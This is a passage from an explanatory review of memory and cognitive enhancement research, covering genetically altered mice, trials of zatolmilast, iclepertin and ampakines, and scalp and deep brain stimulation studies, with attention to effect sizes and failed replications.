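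A follow-up in rats gives a better idea of what extra NR2B does. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, made the same genetic change and found stronger LTP. In slices of hippocampus, a burst of stimulation raised the synapses' response to 209% of its starting level, compared with 166% in ordinary rats. The behavioural gains were narrower:

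| Test | Where the altered rats did better | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a familiar object | after 1 day and 3 days | after 1 hour or 1 week |
| Water maze | faster in the second and third training sessions; better after the third when some landmarks were missing | no better after the third session with all landmarks present; no better at all after the fifth |
| Remembering which way they last turned in a T-shaped maze | after 3 minutes | no faster at learning the task; no clear advantage after 5 minutes |

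The altered rats learned the platform's position in fewer sessions and remembered objects for some days longer, but ordinary rats caught up after more practice. Faster learning would still help people, since most of education is repetition, but it would not necessarily let them master something they could not have learned otherwise.

Performance can also change for reasons unrelated to memory, such as swimming faster, paying more attention or feeling a shock more keenly. Lee mentions that mice without the gene *Fmr2* seemed to forget where they had received a shock, but they also reacted more slowly to a hot plate, so the shock may have hurt them less. In another strain, better attention might explain the improvement in the maze. Pain sensitivity is a less likely explanation for the NR2B mice's results, because they responded normally to brief pain.

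Another complication is that most laboratory mice live in plain cages. Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function*, start from the established finding that mice learn and remember better after living in stimulating surroundings. Some of what looks like enhancement might therefore be compensation for unstimulating housing, and people, whose surroundings are usually richer, may have less to gain. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to infer a human improvement directly from one in mice.

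### Forty-seven mutants and what they lost

Lee's review lists 47 genetic changes that improved memory in mice. The number is surprisingly high for an organ as complicated as the brain, though most mutations that researchers have tried impair memory instead. In more than half of the 47, researchers had removed or inhibited something, which suggests that a normal mouse holds its own memory formation in check at many points. (Why evolution would leave such brakes in place is a separate question.)

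The list is good evidence that LTP is involved in memory. Researchers had measured LTP in 38 of the strains and found it stronger in 36. But Lee also lists 13 strains in which LTP was stronger and memory was no better, and 12 of these did worse than ordinary mice on at least one test. Mice without PSD-95, a protein that helps to organise receptors at the synapse, had dramatically stronger LTP and severe problems with spatial learning. Most of these mutations also disturb other processes, so they do not show that stronger LTP is itself harmful, but they do mean that researchers can't safely predict better learning from stronger LTP alone.

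Even the successful mutants often had problems, some of which appeared only when researchers ran additional tests:

| Genetic change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| More NR2B | memory for places, objects and shocks | stronger reactions to lasting, inflammatory pain |
| More of the enzyme AC1, which makes cAMP | recognising objects | slower to unlearn a fear |
| Less calcineurin activity, a brake on potentiation | memory for shocks and for foods that caused illness | slower to unlearn either |
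| No FKBP12, a brake on protein production | memory for shocks | trouble learning a platform's new position; preference for familiar objects; more repetitive behaviour |
| No GCN2, an enzyme that promotes ATF4 | water maze, after weak training | memory for the place of a shock |

Slower unlearning is a serious drawback. An animal loses a fear by learning that a place has become safe, not just by forgetting. A mouse that still freezes long after the shocks have stopped has a durable memory that is no longer useful. Not all the altered mice have this problem, and the original NR2B mice unlearned fear faster than normal. The effect apparently depends on which part of the memory mechanism researchers alter, and perhaps on where in the brain they alter it.

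Lee thinks the side effects occur because most of these mutations affect the whole forebrain or the whole body, while different regions handle different kinds of learning. The increased pain in the NR2B mice fits this explanation, because the extra gene was also active in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, where it presumably made synapses more responsive too.

Timing also matters. A protein called p25 improved memory when mice briefly made extra amounts of it, but chronic activation caused learning deficits. Lissek points out that the genes that CREB and similar proteins control normally switch on within minutes of an experience and stay active for some hours. Neither a mutation that permanently strengthens one step nor a daily pill would reproduce that pattern. Lissek adds that the body tends to counteract a drug's effect over time, so people may need doses high enough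 to cause side effects.

### Zatolmilast, from mouse to patient

Zatolmilast is a drug that partly inhibits PDE4D. The small company Tetra developed it under the name BPN14770, and the Japanese firm Shionogi bought Tetra in 2020. As the theory predicted, single doses raised cAMP in the brain, strengthened the later phase of LTP and improved long-term memory in mice engineered to have a human-like form of PDE4D, according to *Clinical Development of Targeted Fragile X Syndrome Treatments*.

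Its main trials were in people with fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. In this condition, a gene on the X chromosome, *FMR1*, is silent and cAMP levels tend to be low, so a drug that slows the breakdown of cAMP is a logical treatment. *From Discovery to Innovative Translational Approaches in 80 Years of Fragile X* cites the fact that very rare mutations in the PDE4D gene are associated with intellectual disability as another reason to think that the enzyme matters to human thought.

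The animal evidence for this use was thin. In *Multiple Behavior Phenotypes of the Fragile-X Syndrome Mouse Model*, Gurney, Cogram and colleagues (2017) gave the drug for 14 days to mice without the *Fmr1* gene. The mice became less agitated and more sociable, and built better nests. These are signs of more normal behaviour, but not of better memory or reasoning. *From Discovery to Innovative Translational Approaches* calls it surprising that this study alone was enough to start trials in patients.

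Berry-Kravis, Harnett and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibition of phosphodiesterase-4D in adults with fragile X syndrome*, tested zatolmilast in 30 men aged 18 to 41. Each man took the drug for one 12-week period and a placebo for another, in random order. The researchers mainly wanted to check that the drug was safe, and found that it was. Cognition was a secondary outcome, and the men scored 5.31 points higher with the drug than with the placebo on a composite from the NIH Toolbox, a computerised set of tests. Caregivers, who didn't know which treatment the men were taking, also rated the men's language and daily functioning higher with the drug.

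The Toolbox's standard scale has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so 5.31 points on it would be about a third of a standard deviation, more than the pooled estimate for any stimulant in healthy people. The composite combines vocabulary and oral reading, so it measures crystallised rather than fluid ability. Twelve weeks is a short time for an adult to noticeably expand their vocabulary. Some of the improvement may have come from the men being calmer or more willing to answer, which would still be a benefit but a different effect from the one in the mice.

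Randi Hagerman, a leading fragile X physician, called the result "very, very exciting" (Landhuis, 2021, *Drug boosts cognition in men with fragile X syndrome*). Two larger placebo-controlled trials followed, with 334 participants in total (Meglio, 2026, *Advances in Fragile X Syndrome Therapeutics*).

Both trials missed their primary endpoints, the outcomes the company had chosen in advance to judge whether the drug worked. Shionogi (2026) announced the results in a letter to families on 13 May. For adults aged 18 to 45, the primary endpoint was the same Toolbox composite that had improved in the small trial. For adolescents aged 9 to 17, it was caregivers' ratings of language and communication and of daily function. Several press reports give the Toolbox composite as the primary endpoint for both age groups, but the letter lists it only for adults.

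The adults' caregivers did report significantly more improvement in language and daily function with zatolmilast than with placebo. Shionogi calls this suggestive but not conclusive. It is some evidence of a benefit, because caregivers in the placebo group should have had the same expectations, and caregivers may notice changes in everyday life that a computerised test misses. However, the adolescent trial used the same kind of rating as its main measure and found no significant benefit. One positive secondary result among several negative ones could also easily be due to chance.

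Some families are convinced that the drug works. FRAXA's *Shionogi Update on Zatolmilast Fragile X Clinical Trial Findings* (2026), from a research charity run by parents of people with fragile X, mentions continuing positive feedback and attributes the trial's results to the difficulty of measuring improvement. That may be right, but hopeful families watching closely for progress would also give positive feedback if the drug did nothing, particularly in the extension study, where everyone knows that they are taking it. Meglio reports that a second PDE4D inhibitor, MRM-3379, which reaches much higher levels in the brain than in the blood, is in a trial with results due in 2027. If it succeeds, zatolmilast's own properties may have been the problem, rather than the choice of PDE4D as a target.

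### Iclepertin and the ampakines

The NMDA receptor needs a helper molecule, glycine or D-serine, as well as glutamate. A transporter called GlyT1 removes glycine from the synapse. Boehringer Ingelheim's drug iclepertin blocks this transporter, so glycine builds up and the receptor responds more strongly. Of the drugs in this section, iclepertin comes closest to the idea behind the NR2B mouse, although it does not prolong the receptor's current in the same way.

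The company tested iclepertin in people with schizophrenia, which often impairs memory and attention and which many researchers link to underactive NMDA receptors. The drug had already improved working memory and social recognition in rodents. In a 12-week trial of 509 patients, listed in *Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, cognition improved significantly more with the two highest of four doses than with placebo.

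Three later trials, with more than three times as many patients between them, did not confirm it. Keefe, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia*, gave 1,835 patients in 41 countries either 10 milligrams of iclepertin or a placebo daily for 26 weeks. They measured cognition with a set of tests whose overall score has a standard deviation of 10 in the healthy population. Psychiatric Times' *Iclepertin Found Ineffective in Treating Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (2025) reports that scores rose by 2.293 points with the drug and 2.166 with the placebo. The difference was about 0.13 points, or roughly a hundredth of a standard deviation.

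This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.40 to 0.65 points, and an effect usually called small would have been 2 points. The trials therefore ruled out even a third of a small effect at this dose in these patients. Scores probably rose in both groups because of practice with the tests or other features of taking part.

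The investigators concluded that raising the level of a helper molecule may not be enough to treat cognitive problems in most people with schizophrenia. The result does not show whether the drug failed to strengthen the relevant synapses or whether stronger NMDA signalling fails to improve thinking in this illness.

Ampakines act one step later, on the AMPA receptors that carry most fast signals and that multiply at a synapse during LTP. According to *Diversity of AMPA Receptor Ligands*, they keep the receptor open longer or slow its loss of sensitivity, but only when glutamate is already present. This was their main attraction, because they should amplify signals the brain is already sending rather than create new ones. They also came less purely from theory than iclepertin did. *Positive AMPA and Kainate Receptor Modulators and Their Therapeutic Potential* traces one large family of them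 to piracetam and aniracetam, two of the earliest drugs people took as memory enhancers.

The ampakine CX516 had a similar history to the other two drugs. It seemed to improve cognition in a small study of patients with schizophrenia, but a larger one found no effect (*Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Studying Schizophrenia, Negative Symptoms, and the Glutamate System*). Most drugs of this type have not got beyond early clinical development. *Diversity of AMPA Receptor Ligands* attributes this to animal models that represent human disorders poorly, to how the body handles the drugs, and to a limited understanding of how they work.

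### Do failures in patients count against enhancement?

All the large trials enrolled patients, so they are only indirect evidence about healthy people. Treatment may be easier than enhancement. If a person with fragile X has too little cAMP, a drug that raises it only has to restore a normal level, while a healthy person would have to benefit from more than the normal amount. On this reasoning, a drug's failure in patients makes it less likely to work in healthy people.

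But a patient's brain may also lack something the drug depends on. *FMR1* is silent throughout development in most people with the syndrome, and extra cAMP cannot replace the protein the gene would have made. *The Emerging Role of Phosphodiesterase Inhibitors in Fragile X Syndrome* describes a mouse experiment that supports this possibility. Long-term zatolmilast treatment increased protein production in the brains of ordinary mice but had little effect on it in mice with the fragile X mutation. Since lasting memories need new protein, healthy brains might respond better than the trials suggest.

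The same review states that zatolmilast improved working memory in healthy older adults. This is the most direct human evidence for enhancement from any of the three programmes, but it comes from early development, when trials are usually small and mainly test safety. Zatolmilast and CX516 also looked promising in small trials of patients, as did iclepertin in a trial of 509 patients. A convincing test in healthy people would need several hundred volunteers in each group, and would have to measure both their memory and whether they could still unlearn things.

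## Weak electrical currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp. Researchers can aim the electrodes at one part of the brain, whereas a swallowed drug reaches all of it. The equipment is cheap, requires no surgery and is on sale to the public. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* (Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 449 people who used tDCS at home, just over half of them for enhancement. The method also has a physiological rationale, since early experiments showed that weak currents change how readily neurons respond.

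### What a milliamp does to a neuron

Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* that researchers in most studies attach two electrodes, often saline-soaked sponges. The positive electrode, or anode, usually goes over the brain region of interest. For memory and reasoning, this is typically the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper forehead that helps people hold information in mind and work with it. The negative electrode, or cathode, often goes above the opposite eye. The current rises gradually to 1 or 2 milliamps, holds for perhaps 20 minutes and then fades.

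Much of this current runs through the scalp from one electrode to the other and never enters the brain, because skin conducts electricity far better than bone. The rest produces an electric field in the cortex of less than about 1 volt per metre, which changes the voltage across a neuron's membrane by a few tenths of a millivolt at most. A resting neuron typically needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire.

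The current therefore cannot make a quiet neuron fire, but it may trigger a neuron that signals from other cells have already brought close to firing. On the standard account, neurons under the anode become slightly more likely to fire and those under the cathode slightly less likely. Researchers combine tDCS with practice because practice activates particular neurons, and if the current makes those neurons fire a little more, their synapses might strengthen more.

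The standard account is too simple. The effect on a neuron depends on the cell's orientation in the electric field, and because the cortex is folded, neighbouring patches can lie in opposite directions. Increasing the current or the duration does not reliably strengthen the effect, and can reverse it. Santander and colleagues also cite experiments in which 1 milliamp made motor neurons less excitable while 2 milliamps made them more excitable, and another in which 1 milliamp raised excitability for the first 13 minutes and lowered it over the next 13.

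### tDCS with and without training

Results for tDCS on its own are mixed. *Meta-analysis of variance in tDCS effects on response inhibition* (Lasogga, Gramegna and colleagues, 2024) pooled 53 single-session studies, mostly in healthy people, that measured the ability to hold back a response. Overall, real current was not significantly better than sham. Performance improved slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations, on tests in which a signal prompts people to cancel a response they have already begun, but not on tests in which they only have to ignore certain items.

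The evidence is somewhat better for combining the current with training. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues pooled 135 effect sizes from 23 trials in healthy adults. The figures below measure the effect that the current added to the training.

| Working-memory tests | Studies | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 | 0.191 | 0.062 to 0.320 |
| The trained task | 9 | 0.424 | 0.180 to 0.667 |
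| Untrained tasks | 19 | 0.130 | −0.040 to 0.301 |
| Any task, at a later follow-up | 10 | 0.182 | 0.000 to 0.364 |

The overall benefit is small. It is statistically significant for the tasks people practised but not for the untrained ones. The difference between the two estimates was not significant (0.293, interval −0.039 to 0.626), so this does not establish that the benefit fails to transfer. The current may help equally with both kinds of task or only with the practised ones. Many of the untrained tasks closely resembled the training, and all of them measured working memory, so the analysis provides no evidence about reasoning.

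After allowing for sampling error, Wang and colleagues estimated that the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.56 (a variance of 0.318). If those effects follow a bell curve around an average of 0.19, more than a third of them are below zero. Nearly all of this variation was between measures within the same study rather than between studies. This is some evidence against the idea that some laboratories have found the right settings and others have not, although 23 studies can't separate the two sources of variation very precisely.

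The reviewers also rated the risk of bias for each type of outcome in each study, and only one of the 40 ratings was "low". They found no clear sign of publication bias, but they did not search trial registries or other sources of unpublished work.

### Rhythms and noise

Two related methods use a changing current instead of a constant one. Large groups of neurons tend to fire in rhythm, and one of the methods, transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), reverses the current at a chosen frequency to synchronize their firing with it. Researchers often choose the theta rhythm, roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, because it is linked to memory and attention.

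Transcranial random noise stimulation (tRNS) varies the current unpredictably, often between 100 and 640 cycles a second. *Dissociable components of visual perceptual learning characterized by non-invasive brain stimulation* explains that this avoids imposing any one rhythm and that the two electrodes have the same effect. One proposed mechanism is stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 and a faint signal peaks at 9, so the signal alone never makes it fire. With a little random variation added, the neuron fires mostly at the signal's peaks, so its firing carries information about the signal. With too much variation, it fires at any time, and its firing no longer carries that information.

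Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training-induced cognitive coupling emerges under sham but not active transcranial electrical stimulation*, tested tACS and tDCS in 55 healthy people aged 60 to 85. Each person had ten 20-minute sessions over four weeks, with either a direct current, a current that alternated four times a second, or a sham that ran for only 30 seconds. In the first five sessions they practised a working-memory task, pressing a key when a letter or square matched one shown a step or two earlier, and in the last five they did balance exercises. The participants, experimenters and analysts did not know who was in which group.

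Every group improved. In one test, people had to report the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. Four weeks after training, their average response time had fallen from 1,401 to 1,126 milliseconds with sham, from 1,332 to 1,112 with alternating current and from 1,344 to 1,171 with direct current. On some parts of a separate attention test, only the sham group became significantly faster. That group had started slowest on the test and had the most room to improve, so the result does not necessarily mean that the currents did harm. With 18 or 19 people per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit, and these were secondary outcomes. Side effects were mild. The most common was tingling, which people in the sham group reported about as often as the others.

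The results of smaller tACS studies conflict. *Gamma tACS over the prefrontal and parietal cortices enhances episodic memory performance* found that healthy young adults had better delayed memory with stimulation at a faster rhythm, but calls the evidence preliminary. *Theta Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Over the Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex* found that memory for pictures did not differ between real and sham stimulation.

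A recent trial of random noise stimulation was more encouraging. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72 young adults learned arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. For some problems they had to apply a new formula, and for others they had to memorise the answers. A third of the volunteers received noise over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a third over the parietal cortex further back, and a third received sham stimulation. The prefrontal group solved the formula problems faster than the sham group but was no faster on the memorised ones. Parietal stimulation had no significant effect on either.

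In the fitted model, the advantage shrank from about 0.45 seconds per problem on the first day, when the sham group took nearly 3 seconds, to about 0.12 seconds on the fifth. This narrowing was just short of statistical significance, and it could mean that both groups were approaching their best possible speed. But the stimulation seems to have given an early advantage rather than a lasting gain in ability. Tests before and after the course showed no sign that it had improved working memory.

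Zacharopoulos and colleagues had expected the noise to work by changing levels of the transmitters glutamate and GABA, but brain scans showed no reliable change in either. The people who benefited were those whose frontal and parietal regions had been less closely connected at the start.

### Why the results scatter

A device set to 2 milliamps delivers different doses to different people because their skulls vary in thickness and their brains in shape. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* cites evidence that people with larger heads receive weaker electric fields. The position of the electrodes also matters, including that of the cathode, which researchers often treat as a minor detail even though it helps determine the current's path. Lasogga and colleagues add that nicotine can cancel some of the after-effects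 of tDCS, so a volunteer's recent nicotine use may affect the outcome.

As with stimulants, a current could help some people and hinder others without changing the average. Scores would then vary more with real current than with sham. Across their 53 studies, Lasogga and colleagues found that the spread relative to the average score was the same in both conditions, with a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.93 to 1.07).

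This result counts against large individual differences in response to the current, but it does not rule out moderate ones. If people's responses have a standard deviation of s, measured in units of the ordinary spread in scores, and do not depend on how well they perform without the current, the overall spread grows by a factor of √(1 + s²). The upper limit of 1.07 allows s to be as large as 0.38, about twice the average benefit that Wang and colleagues found. If the current mainly helps weak performers, it would also bring scores closer together, which could completely hide the variation in responses.

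Researchers also have too many settings to choose from. Santander and colleagues examined ten features of tDCS experiments, including the target region, strength and duration of the current, across 721 effects from 106 reports on healthy young adults. Even with only two options per feature, there would be 1,024 possible experiments. Most of the features had no consistent effect on performance. The clearest pattern concerned experimental design rather than stimulation. Effects were larger when the same people received real and sham current on different days than when researchers compared separate groups. No simple relationship between dose and benefit emerged, but the current's effect on excitability can reverse as the current changes, which may have hidden one.

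Small samples would produce scattered results even if everyone responded identically to the current. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation improves cognitive functions in healthy subjects*, for example, compared ten people who received real current with twelve who received sham stimulation. Groups of that size have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance in a simple comparison. Only five of the 53 studies in the analysis by Lasogga and colleagues were preregistered, with the researchers' plans publicly recorded in advance. Readers of the other 48 can less easily rule out that the researchers chose among several scores after seeing the data.

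Researchers have the same freedom when they pool studies. Alsalti and colleagues tried to recalculate three meta-analyses of tDCS and motor learning, two on stroke patients and one on trainee surgeons. By following the published descriptions, they could match only 16 of the 47 effect sizes to within 0.05. The original studies often reported several outcomes, and the meta-analyses did not make clear which figures they had used. The pooled effects fell from 0.59 to 0.54, from 0.62 to 0.45 and from 0.66 to 0.42, the last based on just two studies. All three benefits remained, though the one for surgeons was no longer significant. Alsalti and colleagues did not choose the meta-analyses systematically, so the three cannot represent the whole field, and findings on motor learning may not apply to reasoning. Still, a drop of 0.15 would remove most of the effect that Wang and colleagues found.

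### Personal doses and repeated sessions

Defenders of scalp stimulation can reply that most experiments have given everyone the same current, often only once. The average effect would be small because it would combine people who received too little, too much and about the right amount. Researchers could address this by adjusting the dose to each person's head and repeating the sessions.

Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, tested the first part of this reply with random noise stimulation. They sent headsets to 103 people, who watched simulated aircraft for rare collision courses. An algorithm learned from the results which strength of current suited a person's head circumference and initial performance. Larger heads needed more current, and both too little and too much made performance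 worse.

The researchers then gave new volunteers a personalised current, a fixed 1.5 milliamps or sham. The three groups did not differ overall (p = 0.77). Among people who initially performed below the median, those given the personalised current improved more than the others, while better performers did not benefit. This fits the mathematics trial, which Roi Cohen Kadosh also worked on, where people likely to learn slowly benefited most. But the subgroups contained only about a dozen people each, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with a neurotechnology company. An independent trial would need to recruit low performers from the outset. Head circumference is only a rough guide to anatomy, so the result is weak evidence about doses based on brain scans.

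*Dual transcranial electromagnetic stimulation of the precuneus boosts human long-term memory* used scans to personalise the stimulation for each of 20 people, and found better long-term memory when it combined magnetic pulses with tACS. Nobody received the same combination without personalisation, so the experiment cannot show whether personalisation helped.

Hopes for repeated sessions often rest on the results of single sessions. *Chinese scientists develop non-invasive brain stimulation approach* (Global Times, December 2026) reported that 20 minutes of a new electrical method, meant to influence deeper brain regions, had raised healthy volunteers' rate of learning from rewards by 10%. One of the researchers expects several sessions to do more. If "learning rate" has its usual technical meaning here, it is how far people revise their expectations after each surprise. A higher rate in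 this sense is not always better, because someone who revises too much will overreact to chance.

Longer courses have had mixed results. *Boosting working memory in the elderly* found that 16 days of alternating current improved older adults' accuracy on a working-memory task, and that the benefit grew with repetition. However, Jiang and colleagues found that ten sessions of stimulation added nothing to training, and they cite two earlier courses of tDCS, of 9 and 20 sessions, that also failed to improve older people's working memory. According to Wang and colleagues, training improved performance in the large, rigorous ACT trials, but real current had no consistent advantage over sham on the main outcomes.

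## Electrodes implanted in the memory system

Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Unlike the weak fields from scalp electrodes, this current can make nearby neurons and nerve fibres fire, and it can reach the hippocampus directly. Surgeons have used the method to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease since 1987. Gupta, Vardalakis and Wagner (2023), in *Neuroprosthetics*, contrast that success with work on memory and other mental functions, which is still at an early stage.

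### Patients who already have electrodes

Putting electrodes into a healthy brain for a memory experiment would be hard to justify, so nearly all of this research involves people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control someone's seizures, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they first implant electrodes and record brain activity for about a week while the patient stays in hospital. Some patients agree to take memory tests during that time, and researchers can pass small currents through the electrodes already there.

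Patients generally can't feel these currents, so researchers can switch them on and off within a session and compare each person's scores with and without stimulation, and there is little risk of a placebo effect.

The arrangement also limits what the results can show. Surgeons position the electrodes to find seizures, so researchers must use whatever sites are available, which differ between patients. Epilepsy often affects memory too. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History*, expected nearly all of their patients to have some memory impairment or brain injury. Stimulation that helps such patients may be counteracting the illness rather than improving normal memory. And since surgeons soon remove the electrodes, most of these experiments can't show whether a benefit would last for months.

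A few studies have tested patients with conditions other than epilepsy. *Deep-brain stimulation of the human nucleus accumbens-medial septum enhances memory formation*, for example, tested people who had implants for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one with anorexia. Stimulation improved their memory for pictures, so the benefits are probably not limited to people with epilepsy, but these patients were not healthy volunteers.

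### Fixed trains of pulses

The simplest method is to deliver the same train of pulses whatever the brain is doing. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists three early studies that stimulated only the hippocampus, and memory got worse in all three.

Suthana, Haneef and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Enhancement and Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Entorhinal Area*, instead stimulated the entorhinal area, the main gateway to the hippocampus. Their electrodes touched a bundle of fibres that includes the perforant path, which Bliss and Lømo had stimulated in their LTP experiments. Six patients played a computer game in which they drove passengers to six stores in a virtual town. In the first three rounds, the researchers applied current in five-second bursts, at 50 pulses a second, whenever a patient was driving to one of three chosen stores.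 In the fourth round, they left the current off and measured how much longer each patient's route was than the shortest possible one.

The excess distance was 64% smaller on average for stores that patients had learned with stimulation, and all six patients improved. If the current did nothing, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If even one patient had not improved, that comparison would not have been statistically significant. Stimulating the hippocampus itself had no effect.

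A larger study, *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs et al., 2016), also used 50 pulses a second but found the opposite in 49 patients. The tasks were to return to the location of a hidden object in a virtual environment and to memorise lists of 12 words. Stimulating either the entorhinal region or the hippocampus worsened performance on both tasks.

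The precise position of the electrodes might explain the conflict. The entorhinal area contains grey matter, made up of cell bodies and their local circuits, and white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect brain regions. In a commentary on the two studies, Young and Deisseroth suggest that stimulating fibres is closer to normal communication because the signals reach distant cells through their ordinary synapses. They mention unpublished data from Suthana's group in which only white-matter stimulation improved memory. But the scans that researchers use to locate electrodes after surgery are often too coarse to show which kind of tissue an electrode is in.

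The form of the pulses and the type of memory may also matter. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, Titiz, Hill and colleagues (2017) used much thinner electrodes, weaker currents and bursts like those that produce LTP in rodents. Among 13 patients, stimulation on the right, but not the left, improved memory for pictures of people. In *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory*, Jun, Kim and Chung (2019) found that stimulating the hippocampus helped patients remember pairs of words. Fixed stimulation of these regions can evidently either improve or impair memory, and nobody can yet predict which from the anatomy alone.

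### A year of stimulation in Alzheimer's disease

The fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus, became a target for stimulation by accident. According to *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, doctors stimulating the hypothalamus to treat obesity noticed an improvement in learning and memory. Researchers then stimulated the fornix continuously in six people with mild Alzheimer's disease, and the cortex began to use more glucose, a sign of greater activity.

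The next trial, ADvance, was larger, double-blind and had a proper control group. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease at seven centres. For 12 months, some participants received 130 pulses a second while the others' devices stayed off. The stimulation again had a strong effect on brain metabolism, but Young and Deisseroth report that it did not improve memory, the primary outcome.

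Researchers have since looked for groups who might have benefited. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, cite a possible benefit in participants aged 65 or over. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* compared patients' electrode positions to find the best place to stimulate. Both ideas could help design another trial, but searching through 42 people after a negative result will often produce a favourable subgroup by chance. *Neuromodulatory interventions for Alzheimer's disease*, a review from October 2026, still describes the evidence that deep brain stimulation improves cognition in Alzheimer's patients as limited and inconsistent.

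Alzheimer's disease destroys neurons, so the same stimulation might do more in an intact brain. But the trial shows that a treatment can make a memory circuit more active without improving memory.

### Stimulating only during lapses

Someone reading a list of words may store one well and the next badly, and brain recordings differ slightly between the two. *Direct brain stimulation modulates encoding states and memory performance in humans* (2017) started from the idea that the effect of a pulse depends on this state. A pulse may disrupt memory if it arrives while the brain is storing a word well, but during a lapse there is little to disrupt and it might help. Pulses delivered on a fixed schedule could therefore help with some words and interfere with others.

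Closed-loop stimulation tries to deliver pulses only during memory lapses. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues tested it in 25 epilepsy patients (*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, 2018).

The researchers began by recording brain activity without stimulating. In at least three sessions, each patient saw lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic to prevent rehearsal, and then recalled as many of the words as possible. For every word, the researchers measured the strength of brain activity at each electrode, at frequencies from 3 to 180 cycles a second, and noted whether the patient later recalled the word.

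A computer program called a classifier then learned to predict recall from the recordings. It used logistic regression, which combines all the measurements into a single probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the strength of activity at one electrode and frequency. Each w is a weight, positive if that activity tends to precede recall and negative if it tends to precede forgetting, and b is a constant. With 100 recording sites and eight frequencies, the program would have to estimate 800 weights from perhaps 900 words, so the weights could easily reflect chance patterns instead of real ones. The researchers therefore used a version of the method that penalises large weights.

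In later sessions the classifier ran while the patient studied new lists. Whenever p fell below 0.5, the system delivered half a second of pulses through one pair of electrodes. On other lists it calculated p but delivered no pulses, so the researchers could compare similar lapses with and without stimulation.

The classifiers were only slightly better than chance. Given one word that the patient later recalled and one that the patient forgot, they assigned the recalled word the higher probability of recall about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the pulses must therefore have arrived when the patient's memory was working normally.

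Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by a relative 15%. Those patients had recalled about 26% of words in the recording sessions, so this increase would take them to about 30%, or roughly half a word more on each list of 12. The result was only just significant (P = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the statistical model). Stimulating other regions slightly reduced recall, though not significantly. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance* had also found an improvement from stimulating the lateral temporal cortex when it compared four regions in 22 patients.

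### Timing and white matter

The 2018 experiment could not show that the timing mattered, because nobody received pulses in the lateral temporal cortex at random moments. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) later provided that comparison by accident. It covered 47 patients, 14 of them from the earlier work. For 13 of the 47, a labelling error had scrambled the classifier's training data, so its predictions were no better than chance and the pulses came at arbitrary times.

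Recall rose by a statistically significant 10.4% in the patients with working classifiers and fell by a non-significant 3.4% in those with scrambled ones. The difference between the two groups, which tests whether timing matters, was not significant (P = 0.08). The data favour well-timed pulses but don't rule out that the difference arose by chance.

Electrode position made a clearer difference. Among the patients with working classifiers, Ezzyat and colleagues divided the stimulation sites into thirds by their distance from the nearest white matter. Recall improved by 28% at the closest sites, by 1.5% at the middle ones and by 0.6% at the furthest. Half of the sites were less than 1.6 millimetres from white matter. Among the closest sites, recall improved more where the site's slow rhythms were more closely linked to those in the patient's memory network. These results fit Young and Deisseroth's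 suggestion that pulses work best when fibres carry them to distant regions.

The 28% figure comes from only about 13 sites, so it may well shrink in a larger sample. Mo and colleagues also warn against treating white matter as the better target everywhere, because the studies that favour it tested different kinds of memory. A stricter test would choose the sites in advance, but researchers can rarely do that because surgeons place the electrodes for other reasons.

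### Copying the hippocampus's own signals

A classifier determines when to stimulate, but the pulses are the same for every word. The hippocampal prosthesis is more ambitious because it is designed to supply the firing pattern the hippocampus would produce when it stores something successfully.

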